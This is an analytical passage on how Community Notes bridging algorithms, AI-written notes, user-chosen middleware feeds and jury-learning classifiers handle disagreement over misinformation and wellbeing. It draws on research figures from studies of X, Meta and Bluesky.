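When all four approve, the factor can't explain it, because a factor that raised the prediction for one pair would lower it for the other. When the pairs split, the factor explains everything. In the last case an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0.5 would fit equally well, and the uneven penalty gives five-sixths of the credit to the factor. (These figures leave out a general pull towards zero, which is strong when a note has few ratings.)

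X's core rule requires an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between -0.5 and 0.5, so only the note that all four liked would qualify. Notes must also pass further checks, and X now runs other scoring models alongside this one.

### Why a good note can wait

The pull towards zero works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings from people who found it no more helpful than expected. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates what this means for a note with k real ratings. On average, its raters must find it more helpful than the rest of the model predicts by at least

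0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

The required gap is about 0.76 for a note with 10 ratings and 0.47 for one with 50. If the model predicts a rating of 0.3 from each of ten people, their actual ratings can exceed the prediction by only 0.7, so the note would fail even if all ten rated it "helpful". *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the programme at SpaceXAI, treats ten ratings as the effective minimum.

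The rule stops a few friends from pushing a note through, but it also holds back notes that few people see. Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every core requirement except the intercept. About a third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

By the same arithmetic, mild approval can cause a note to fail. If ten raters exceed the prediction by 0.76 on average, the intercept is just above 0.40. An eleventh rater who exceeds it by 0.3 also likes the note more than expected, but lowers the intercept to just under 0.40.

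Li and Bakker's experiment shows how much exposure matters. Raters of every political leaning preferred the notes written by the researchers' language model, yet X published 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes on the same posts. The model's notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher than the human notes.

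Laprevotte proposes that, with some safeguards, X publish a note once its support on each side is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of five notes already published. Applied to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. Laprevotte checked the quality of the added notes using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. About 86% of these ratings were favourable for the added notes, slightly below the 91% for all the notes X published.

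### What notes do to false posts

Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of a note by comparing posts that received one with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of similar posts without a note. Miller and colleagues report that Slaughter's team found reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared. Another team estimated that a note reduced spread by 62% and found that it roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

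These effects are large, but they begin only when the note appears. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X published 8.3% of proposed notes between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Laprevotte puts the current share at about 9% and cites research in which notes became visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note cuts the remaining fifth by 46%, it reduces total engagement by only about 9%. The delay matters most when events move quickly. The think tank Demos, quoted in VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, found that notes failed to mitigate the falsehoods that fuelled the unrest in Britain in summer 2024, partly because users mostly couldn't see them.

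Most published notes that researchers have checked were accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable test because notes can cite good evidence. The figure also measures only the accuracy of notes, not how many misleading posts display one. In an earlier study that Truong and colleagues cite, 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note never displayed it.

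Patchy coverage can itself do some harm. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. A reader used to seeing notes may assume a post without one is accurate, even though its note is still awaiting ratings.

### Notes written by AI

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, though people still do all the rating. A developer's system must first submit 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks, such as one that at least 95% of the links work. Its daily allowance then depends on how many of its notes raters accept. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day, from humans and AI together, had risen by 86% a year later.

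The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to the company. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters accepted, and it was usually faster than human writers and other AI writers. AI and human writers often seem to cover different posts, since 42% of the posts with a helpful note had proposals only from AI and 30% only from people.

SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's models on data about which notes people had found helpful. Other models then discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to accept, and withdraw notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers a lot of time, and the system used just 22% of their ratings. But it is a form of training on approval, and carries the same risk as when chatbot developers do this. A note that is true but unwelcome to one side may now be discarded before anyone reads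 it.

It also gives the company a large say in which corrections people can vote on. Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer has no special access. It uses the same public interface as everyone else, under the same quotas, and its code is open, so a group that thinks it neglects a subject can build a competitor. That answer is fair as long as competitors exist. Nineteen accounts that had earned the right to publish were still active, but several of them belonged to the company.

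### Meta's version

Meta's contributors also rate notes as helpful or not helpful and choose a reason, and its algorithm looks for agreement among people who have disagreed in the past. Unlike X, Meta doesn't release its algorithm or data, although it says it will publish the data. Truong and colleagues report that Meta has published about 6% of proposed notes.

In November 2025 the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, agreed to advise on which countries Meta should leave out if it expands Community Notes abroad. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, recommends initially leaving out countries with repressive governments, continuing conflicts, poor internet access or a history of organised disinformation. In such places contributors may be afraid to take part, or state-backed accounts may outnumber them. The Board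 also seriously doubted that notes could deal with misinformation linked to harm, because few notes appear and they appear late. However, it did not evaluate how well the programme works in the United States, and Meta gave it only summary figures, in confidence.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network welcomed the opinion and wants notes to complement professional fact-checkers, not replace them (EFCSN, 2026). Its members have an interest in the outcome, since Meta pays many fact-checkers outside the United States, but Meta already has a similar arrangement. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, says that the company, with help from trusted third parties, still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes. Meta therefore remains the arbiter of the falsehoods it considers most dangerous, and bridging applies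 only to the rest.

### When both sides are wrong

People who disagree about most things can still share a mistake. The Oversight Board warns that the main groups in a country may agree on a misleading note about a minority if they share a prejudice against it. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) object more generally that the system treats consensus as a proxy for truth.

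The best reply is that bridging usually stops mistakes that appeal mainly to one party, because the other party's raters reject them. Volunteers also tend to favour notes with good sources, and the sources they cite include professional fact-checks, which bring in expert knowledge. If raters do approve a bad note, the post remains online and people can dispute the correction. None of this catches a mistake that both sides make, so the system needs experts as much as any other lay panel does.

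### When the sides can't agree

A true note can also fail because one side doesn't want to hear it. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) sorted notes into topics by keyword and compared how often X had published them:

| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
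| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Hardly anyone defends fraudulent giveaways, so notes about scams pass easily. The low pass rates for notes about elections and immigration don't prove that raters rejected true notes, because bitter disputes may also attract more bad notes. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared X's opinion scale with independent measures in 13 countries and concluded that the system does too little about polarising posts around elections.

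Defenders of requiring agreement can argue that showing no note is a milder failure than showing a wrong one. If raters can't agree, readers see the post as they would have without the system, and nobody has imposed a false verdict on them. A writer can also try again with a narrower note that gives a date or a source and leaves out the accusation. This works only when the two sides accept the fact and dispute how to interpret it.

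Some of the organisations that commented to the Oversight Board suggested that notes by certified fact-checkers should appear automatically, or that certified fact-checkers' ratings should count for more. This would get more notes published on disputed subjects, but someone would have to certify the fact-checkers, and users who distrust them would have the same complaint as before.

### More than one divide

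The model places everyone on one line, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. To test whether one is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, giving each rater and note a position on two scales. On smaller sets of ratings, they measured how well models with different numbers of scales predicted ratings left out of the fitting. The typical error was 0.377 with no scale of opinion and 0.309 with one. A second scale reduced it noticeably, to 0.290, but a third lowered it only to 0.289.

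They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They had no direct measure of anyone's trust, and they found that part of the scale may reflect region or language.

Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also barely divided people on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided people most on that scale. The notes in the second group also have low intercepts in the two-scale model, so X's current rule would still reject them, and some may simply be less helpful. The gap in publication rates therefore doesn't show that the single scale suppresses good notes.

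The finding does show that somebody has to decide which disagreements a note must bridge. Suppose a note corrects a false claim about vaccine deaths, and Democrats and Republicans who trust health agencies approve of it, while those who distrust the agencies don't. One could say that the note has bridged the political divide and should appear, or that it hasn't won over the people it was meant for. Requiring agreement on both scales would make notes about vaccines rarer still, while accepting agreement on either would allow notes that one camp regards as official propaganda. According to its documentation, X uses one scale because of the risk of overfitting, and expects to add more as the data grow. More data can make a second scale more accurate, but somebody would still have to decide how the publication rule should use it.

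The Oversight Board recommends extreme caution in countries where the important divisions are religion, caste or language. It suggests that Meta begin in places similar to those where the company has already tested the system.

Ratings are also concentrated among a few people, with the busiest 1% of raters supplying 23% of them. Small language communities have too few raters. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but Greek notes had about half as many ratings, and the difference disappeared after Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for this. Recruiting more Greek raters would therefore do more good than lowering the publication threshold for Greek notes, which would make it easier for a small group to control them.

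### Notes that vanish

Agreement on a note may not last after the note is published. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 43,782 notes that X had displayed up to the middle of 2024. About 30% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about health or politics, or on posts by influential accounts.

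A note attracts many more ratings once everyone can see it. Chuai and colleagues found that people who usually agreed with its author then became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more hostile. Their simulations suggest that the hostile ratings caused many of the notes' disappearances.

Some of these reversals are presumably corrections. A note that turns out to be wrong should be removed, and a system that leaves every decision open to challenge is close to what Mill wanted. But if people were mainly reacting to new evidence, we wouldn't expect the two camps to move in opposite directions. More plausibly, the first raters were a fairly calm group, and publication brought in partisans who wanted to defend or attack the post. X could reduce the problem by giving less weight to ratings that arrive after publication, but that would make real mistakes harder to remove.

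### Raters who block notes

People can also deliberately keep a note from being published. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, so they knew in advance which notes were helpful. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in their realistic scenarios. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, it published none of them.

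X filters out raters whose judgments often differ from the final result. In the simulation, this worked well against a few saboteurs, but once they exceeded 12% of raters, they could change the result and the filter failed to detect them. On X, 12% would be more than 100,000 accounts, so a total breakdown seems unlikely. Blocking a particular note is much easier. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted under X's present rules. Any rule that makes notes harder to block is likely to make bad ones easier to publish. Adding Laprevotte's own rule cut the share of targeted notes that one account could suppress to under 6%, but it raised the share of notes that five accounts working together could push through from 4% to almost 18%.

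Filtering raters by how often they match the outcome may also distort the ratings. X began scoring contributors this way in September 2022, and those with low scores can't write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 42% to 36%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful dropped from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that raters in the minority began to vote with the majority to protect their standing.

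That is possible, but the link between viewpoint and rating would also weaken if people became fairer. Elon Musk also took over the company in October 2022, which may have changed the mix of volunteers and topics. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving each rater a quality score. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by their consistency, so that someone could keep dissenting without losing influence.

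### What the system defines

Community Notes publishes a note only when people who usually disagree find it helpful, and it never produces a finding that the post is misinformation. The note's writer marks the post as misleading or not misleading, and X displays the note only if the writer chose "misleading", but raters judge the note rather than the post. A note may therefore appear on a true post because it adds a useful detail, and even an outright lie may have no note.

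The difference is often an advantage. Suppose a note on the Tribune headline about the doctor who died had said that investigators had not established any link with the vaccine. A supporter of vaccination and a sceptic could both find the note helpful while disagreeing about whether the headline was misinformation. X doesn't need to define misinformation for this to work, and the two readers don't need to agree on a definition.

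But a company can't use the result as a definition of misinformation. A post may lack a note because it is true, because the two sides disagree about it, or because nobody rated the note. A misinformation classifier trained on these outcomes would learn to flag scams but pass many falsehoods about elections. Comparisons between groups need the same care. Renault and colleagues found more notes on Republicans' posts than on Democrats', counting posts whose corrections had won approval from both sides. That is good evidence against simple partisan bias in the corrections, but it isn't a count of each party's falsehoods.

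X still makes decisions that affect which notes appear. It chose the threshold of 0.40, the heavier penalty on intercepts, the single scale and the conditions for becoming a rater. It also chose to ask whether a note is "helpful", and the Oversight Board points out that people in different places may understand this word differently, especially in translation. But these choices apply to all notes and X publishes the code, so it can't easily use them to protect one politician or one claim. A company that makes such choices has much less power than one that rules on each post, provided that outsiders can check how it uses that power, which they can't yet do at Meta.

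### Could bridging define wellbeing?

Andreou and Sirivianos mention that researchers now propose bridging for recommender systems and governance more generally. Two of the feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge already ranked bridging posts higher without a detectable effect on wellbeing, but they selected for constructive conversation rather than agreement about what is good for people.

A company could look for such agreement by asking people with different ideas of a good life to rate ways a chatbot might intervene. Someone who cares most about independence and someone who cares most about friendship might both approve if the chatbot mentioned that the user had been talking for two hours. They would probably disagree about whether it should urge her to phone a friend. The company could make the reminder a default and have the chatbot urge phone calls only for users who ask for that.

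This would be a reasonable way to choose defaults, but it couldn't establish whether the chatbot is good for the lonely user. That depends on the rest of her life and, on many theories, on what she wants. Raters would know little about either unless the company showed them her private conversations. They might also agree too readily. People on the left and the right could easily agree that a contented recluse needs company, and the recluse would then be in the same position as the minorities the Oversight Board worries about.

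Disagreement among raters is also a bigger problem for wellbeing than for notes on posts. A post without an agreed note stays as its author wrote it, but if raters can't agree on what is good for people, the company will probably go on ranking posts by engagement, which isn't neutral.

Bridging might work better within one person. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's impulsive and reflective selves often want different things, much like two political camps. A feed could look for agreement between these two selves by favouring posts that the user opens and, when surveyed the next day, is still glad to have seen. Most users don't bother to answer such surveys, so the company would have to predict many of the answers from the few it had.

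## Letting users choose the standard

A company could let each user choose a standard instead of predicting what its users would endorse on reflection. The platform would still host everyone's posts, but each user would decide who labels, filters or ranks them. One user could see labels from a fact-checking organisation she trusts while her neighbour picked a different organisation or none, so neither would have to accept the other's idea of misinformation.

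The best-known version of this proposal comes from a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In 2020 the group proposed that platforms open themselves to middleware, which is third-party software that users choose to filter, label or rank a platform's content. Fukuyama says in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress. Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, imagines a user who adds a trusted newspaper's fact-checks to Google News, or browses a version of Facebook that Disney has made suitable for children. Keller, a lawyer, also sees a legal advantage, because the First Amendment prevents American lawmakers from forcing platforms to remove much medical and political misinformation but doesn't prevent middleware.

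### Providers, settings and goals

A user who chooses a provider, such as a newspaper or a church, delegates the sorting of posts to it. She has to trust the provider but doesn't need to know how it sorts them. With settings, the platform still sorts the posts, and the user can adjust only what the company has thought to offer, such as a slider for the amount of politics. If she can state her goals in plain language, she doesn't need preset options, but the software has to work out what she means.

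In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon suggested in 2019 letting users state their goals in plain language. A user might say she wanted to get fit or "spend more time with friends", and the system would adjust its recommendations slightly, for example by telling her about social events nearby. Once a month it would also show her how she had divided her time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, and she could set the division she preferred.

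They noted that Facebook already let people move particular friends' posts up the feed, but managing such preferences took so much effort that "almost nobody uses them". They also warned that a control for turning anger down could also turn it up, and that organisations could use such tools to bury criticism of themselves. Even a well-meant filter might hide posts about things that ought to make people angry, such as the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina.

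The warning about censorship resembles Volokh's example of the street cameras. Once a company has built a classifier so that users can hide angry political posts, a government that wants those posts hidden from everyone needs to ask only that the company apply it to all users. Keller expects middleware to have the opposite effect, because putting pressure on one company would no longer change everybody's feed. Which prediction is right probably depends on who runs the filters, since officials would still have to persuade only one company if the platform ran them all.

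### Labels and feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X with more than 45 million users, has come closest to putting middleware into practice. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, describe how its labelling services work:

1. A group of users sets up a service that attaches labels such as "hate speech" or "gore" to posts or accounts.
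2. Other users subscribe to the services they trust.
3. For each label, a subscriber chooses whether to hide the posts, see them behind a warning or ignore the label.
4. Subscribers report posts to the service, and its moderators decide which label, if any, to apply.

One service could therefore label the Tribune headline about the doctor who died "misleading" while another left it alone, and each reader would see the decision of the service she had picked. Bluesky also enforces its own rules, for example against spam. Community labelling had mixed early results. Volunteer moderators struggled with the number of requests, and some services disbanded after internal disagreements.

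Custom feeds, which Bluesky introduced in 2023, let users choose who ranks posts. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends their identifier to an outside server, which returns a ranked list of posts for the app to display. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, reports that Bluesky places no constraints on what the list contains. Most feeds collect posts that contain certain keywords. Others draw on a list of approved accounts, and a few make personalised recommendations.

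People who run feeds still have to make value judgments. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed creators for *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*. One, who runs a feed for an academic community, allows posts about Israel bombing hospitals on the grounds that they are medically relevant, and expects some people to take offence. Facebook makes similar decisions, and this creator consulted the public no more than Facebook does. But a reader who disagrees with the creator can drop the feed and stay on Bluesky with the same friends and followers.

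### Controls on the large platforms

The largest platforms have mostly added settings instead of opening themselves to outside providers. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm, a tool that shows people an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram has inferred they like and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of. The tool covered only short videos at first, and Instagram extended it to the whole app in June 2026. Meta's *User Control* lists other options, including Threads feeds built from topics or accounts that people select.

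Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2026) points out that users of Instagram's Your Algorithm feature can't ask for fewer ads. The feature also works by topic, so it is more useful to someone who wants more posts about health than to someone who wants health claims checked.

European law requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to offer a feed that isn't personalised, such as a chronological one, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Meta offered one, but Facebook and Instagram switched people back to the personalised feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section of it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice, reasoning that having to repeat it leads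 to "choice fatigue". Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months, then made them for most Dutch users in about three. It lost an appeal in March 2026 and has since taken the case to the Supreme Court.

### Ranking by what people want on reflection

User choice may be even more attractive for wellbeing than for misinformation, because people disagree so much about what makes a life good. A lonely user could tell her chatbot that she wants to see her friends more often, and a contented recluse could tell his never to raise the subject. The company wouldn't need a theory of wellbeing to serve them both. But it would still be treating what people want on reflection as the standard, which a hedonist might not accept.

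*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with news articles that shows how the two standards can lead to different recommendations. First, 898 people rated articles on how much they actually wanted to read them and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained models to predict both ratings from a person's reactions to other articles. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions favored different articles.

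| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

For example, the ideal-preference system was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the other system was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. People offered the ideal-preference article were also willing to pay about 19% more per month for the service.

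Participants gave these answers within minutes, though, and some may have felt they ought to value an article about personal finance. The researchers also required everyone to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it. On a real feed, the 60% who didn't choose the ideal-preference article would presumably have skipped it.

### What Twitter users asked to see

Political posts raise a different problem. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted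 to see others like it.

The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than the chronological tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). People liked Twitter's selection slightly better overall (by 0.06) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18), so the ranking wasn't simply giving people the political tweets they preferred.

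The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people wanted to see. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from showing people fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's feed.

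This doesn't prove that people want to hear only from their own side. Engagement ranking had picked about half of the available tweets, so there may have been few civil ones from opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Still, the result suggests that a feed can become more pleasant for its reader without becoming fairer to the people she disagrees with.

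Milli and colleagues also tried a small change that seems to avoid much of this problem. Many tweets had the same score, and the original version broke these ties at random. When the researchers favoured the less hostile tweet, hostility fell greatly and people didn't see more tweets from their own side. A platform could use a shared standard to break ties in this way without overriding users' stated preferences, though somebody would have to choose the standard.

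### How many people choose

Few people use the controls they already have. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, examined internal documents that emerged from American lawsuits against Meta and TikTok. Often fewer than 2% of minors used optional tools such as screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't turn on its break reminders.

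Bluesky attracts people who care about choice, but custom feeds seem to be a minority interest there too. Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 feeds and used likes as a stand-in for subscriptions, which they couldn't observe. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The feeds had 1.32 million likes in total, so at most about 4% of the 33 million accounts they scanned had liked one, though some people will have used a feed without liking it. As the researchers were finishing the paper, the most liked feed became "For You", a personalised feed with much the same type of algorithm as a platform's own.

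The fact that other users keep the default doesn't show that they are happy with it. In a 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling users by default and 9% were opposed. The campaign group People v. Big Tech commissioned the survey, but the gap is large. People may not use controls because they can't find them or because the app keeps undoing their choice, as in the Dutch case. Companies also have reasons to keep controls weak. TikTok's leadership at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%.

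Better controls might not be enough, however. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built feeds from interviews about what participants wanted to see. Participants preferred these feeds to a standard one 40% of the time and preferred the standard one 38% of the time. Feeds they set up by hand did worse, winning 31% of the time. *Compass* (2026) notes that people find it hard to communicate their preferences accurately, and that some researchers show them examples of posts to help. But *PILOT* (2025) cites earlier work in which control increased people's satisfaction and sense of agency, so some may value a control even if it doesn't improve their feed.

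Whatever the reason for low uptake, the default remains the standard for most users. If 1% of users turn on a reminder that cuts their time on an app by a fifth, total use falls by 0.2%. A change to the default that cut everyone's time by 1% would have five times the effect. User choice still protects the people who object most strongly to the default, and a company has more reason to choose a reasonable default if users can easily leave it. But somebody still has to choose the default. One option is to base it on what people say they would ideally want, since Khambatta and colleagues could predict this for people who had never stated their ideals.

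### Choosing flattering falsehoods

People might also use their freedom to avoid the truth. Hogg and colleagues imagine a "QAnon feed" for believers in that conspiracy theory. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) quotes critics who argued that middleware wouldn't stem the flow of toxic content and might even intensify it.

Labels lose some of their value if people have to opt in. Hogg and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Cameron Martel and David Rand, which found that fact-checkers' warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. Those people are the least likely to subscribe to a fact-checking service. Showing labels only to subscribers would respect these people's wishes but probably leave some of them with more false beliefs.

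One reply is that existing feeds aren't reliably accurate either, because people already choose whom to follow and engagement-based ranking doesn't select for accuracy. Some people choose well when given the option. One of the largest custom feeds on Bluesky carries only posts from news organisations that its creator has vetted. Platforms could also help users notice when their choice is one-sided. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) suggests showing users which perspectives their feeds may be missing and letting them compare the results of different algorithms side by side.

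These measures would help people who want to be well informed, but they would do little for someone who has chosen a service because it agrees with him. We can accept, as Mill would, that he has a right to read what he likes, and still not treat his choice as evidence of what is true.

### Children and people in crisis

Letting users choose the standard protects only those able to choose, and many children aren't. vzbv's *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation, concludes that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all fall short of their duties to minors under EU law. For example, strangers could still easily find children's profiles. Parents could choose on a child's behalf, but hardly anyone uses parental controls. Platforms should therefore make the default safe for children rather than rely on settings.

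Adults in a crisis are a harder case, because the same person may have been able to choose a week earlier. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could ask a platform to hide posts about dieting, and to wait a day before acting on any request to show them again. This would largely avoid the objection to paternalism, since the platform would be following their own instructions. But it wouldn't help someone who had never expected to need it, so a chatbot still needs a rule for suicidal users that doesn't depend on their settings.

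### Whether providers become arbiters

Checking posts is expensive, and a small labelling service can't match Facebook's tens of thousands of moderators. Keller recalls the Internet Content Rating Association, which in the early 2000s wanted people to filter websites with lists from organisations they trusted. A user might have blocked the sites on her church's list but allowed those on Planned Parenthood's, so that she could still read about sexual health. The organisations never made the lists, partly because the work was hard and nobody would pay them for it.

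Services could save money by sharing background information, such as translations or explanations of extremist slang. But such information is hard to separate from judgments about it. Keller worries that a shared database would spread the big platforms' verdicts to every service. Users choosing among twenty services could then get nearly the same labels from all of them.

Feed hosting on Bluesky is already somewhat concentrated. Zhou and colleagues cite research finding that one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024. The developer of one widely used tool told them that donations no longer covered its server costs. If volunteers give up, the companies that replace them may need to attract attention to make money, which could give them the same incentives as the platforms.

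A dominant provider isn't a single arbiter if people can easily leave it. A tool such as SkyFeed also has less power than its market share suggests, because its users write their own rules. The more serious risk is that every provider depends on the same source of judgments, even though users can switch between providers.

Privacy makes it harder for new providers to compete. Suppose Keller's cousin writes, in a post only friends can see, that COVID-19 vaccines are a hoax. A fact-checking service can label the post only if it can read it, and the cousin never agreed to that. Keller cites data in which the average Facebook user had 328 friends, only about 54 of whom posted publicly. A service limited to public posts would therefore miss most of what people see from their friends. But giving outside companies access to friends' data led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

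Hogg and colleagues suggest running the provider's software on the platform's own servers, so that the provider never sees the posts. This could solve most of the privacy problem and save small providers a lot of money. But it would be expensive for the platform, which would probably refuse unless somebody paid for it or the law required it.

### What I see and what anyone may see

Some posts harm people who never read them. If someone publishes a woman's home address and urges others to threaten her, she can subscribe to a service that hides the post, but this won't stop anyone from coming to her door. A false rumour about a minority can lead to violence against people who have filtered it out. A parent who chooses a feed full of false claims about measles vaccines may put other people's children at risk.

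Labels can harm third parties too. An author can't opt out of other people's labelling services, and she may lose much of her audience if a popular one wrongly identifies her as a source of misinformation. Hogg and colleagues note that shared blocklists with vague criteria can make people afraid to express dissenting views. Even if readers can choose their own moderators, the people those moderators judge need some way to appeal.

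Users can therefore choose what appears in their feeds, which warnings they see and how hard a chatbot should push them to call a friend. But user choice can't determine what a platform may show to anyone at all, because one person's decision to look away doesn't protect others. Bluesky lets users ignore a "gore" label, but it doesn't let them opt out of its rules on spam. A platform needs common rules on threats and on publishing private addresses, and it has to apply them even to people who would have chosen different ones.

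Many false claims can harm other people without threatening anyone in particular. If enough people believe a false claim that a vaccine causes infertility, some who never saw it will catch the disease. A platform could leave the claim up and let each user decide whether to see a fact-check, or it could show everyone the same correction. The choice depends on how much the claim harms others and how much a correction would reduce that harm. People who disagree about this can't settle it by each choosing their own feed, because the claim can harm people who never see it.

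## Keeping disagreement in the evaluation

A platform that shows everyone the same correction needs a single decision, even when its raters disagree. Most developers get one by giving each post to several raters and keeping the majority's label. A post that six out of ten raters call misleading then gets the same label as one that all ten call misleading, so the data used to train a classifier doesn't show that four raters disagreed.

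Pluralistic evaluation keeps the individual judgments and uses their distribution. The company still has to decide what to do with the post, but it can see how contested the decision is and who disagrees. It can also check how well its software serves people in the minority. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study of a toxic-comment classifier that scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.73 once the researchers took proper account of raters outside the majority.

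A developer could train a classifier to predict the distribution of ratings, for example that 40% of raters will call a comment toxic. Gordon and colleagues don't think this is enough, because a moderator also needs to know who the 40% are. If most of them belong to the group that the comment insults, it may be reasonable to give their view more weight.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets whoever operates a classifier state whose judgments count and in what proportion. The operator fills 12 seats by describing who should sit in each one, such as a conservative woman or a Black man. The software then does the following:

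1. It picks people who fit the descriptions from among the raters who labelled the training data.
2. It predicts how each of them would rate the new comment.
3. It averages the 12 predictions into a verdict.
4. It repeats this with many other juries of the same composition, and reports the median verdict and how often the juries disagreed.

Much like a film recommendation system, the software predicts each person's rating by combining the comment's content with what it has learned about the rater's groups and past labels. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given no information about the rater except their groups was off by 0.81, so people in the same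 group evidently differ a good deal. The ordinary classifier's average error was also much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while with jury learning the two figures were nearly equal (0.65 and 0.62).

The choice of jurors can determine the verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if the jury's average rating is above 1, and the software predicts an average of 1.5 from women and 0.7 from men. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.1, so the comment counts as toxic. If men replace two of the women, the average falls to 0.97 and the comment no longer does. The software can search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses the verdict, which shows the operator how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

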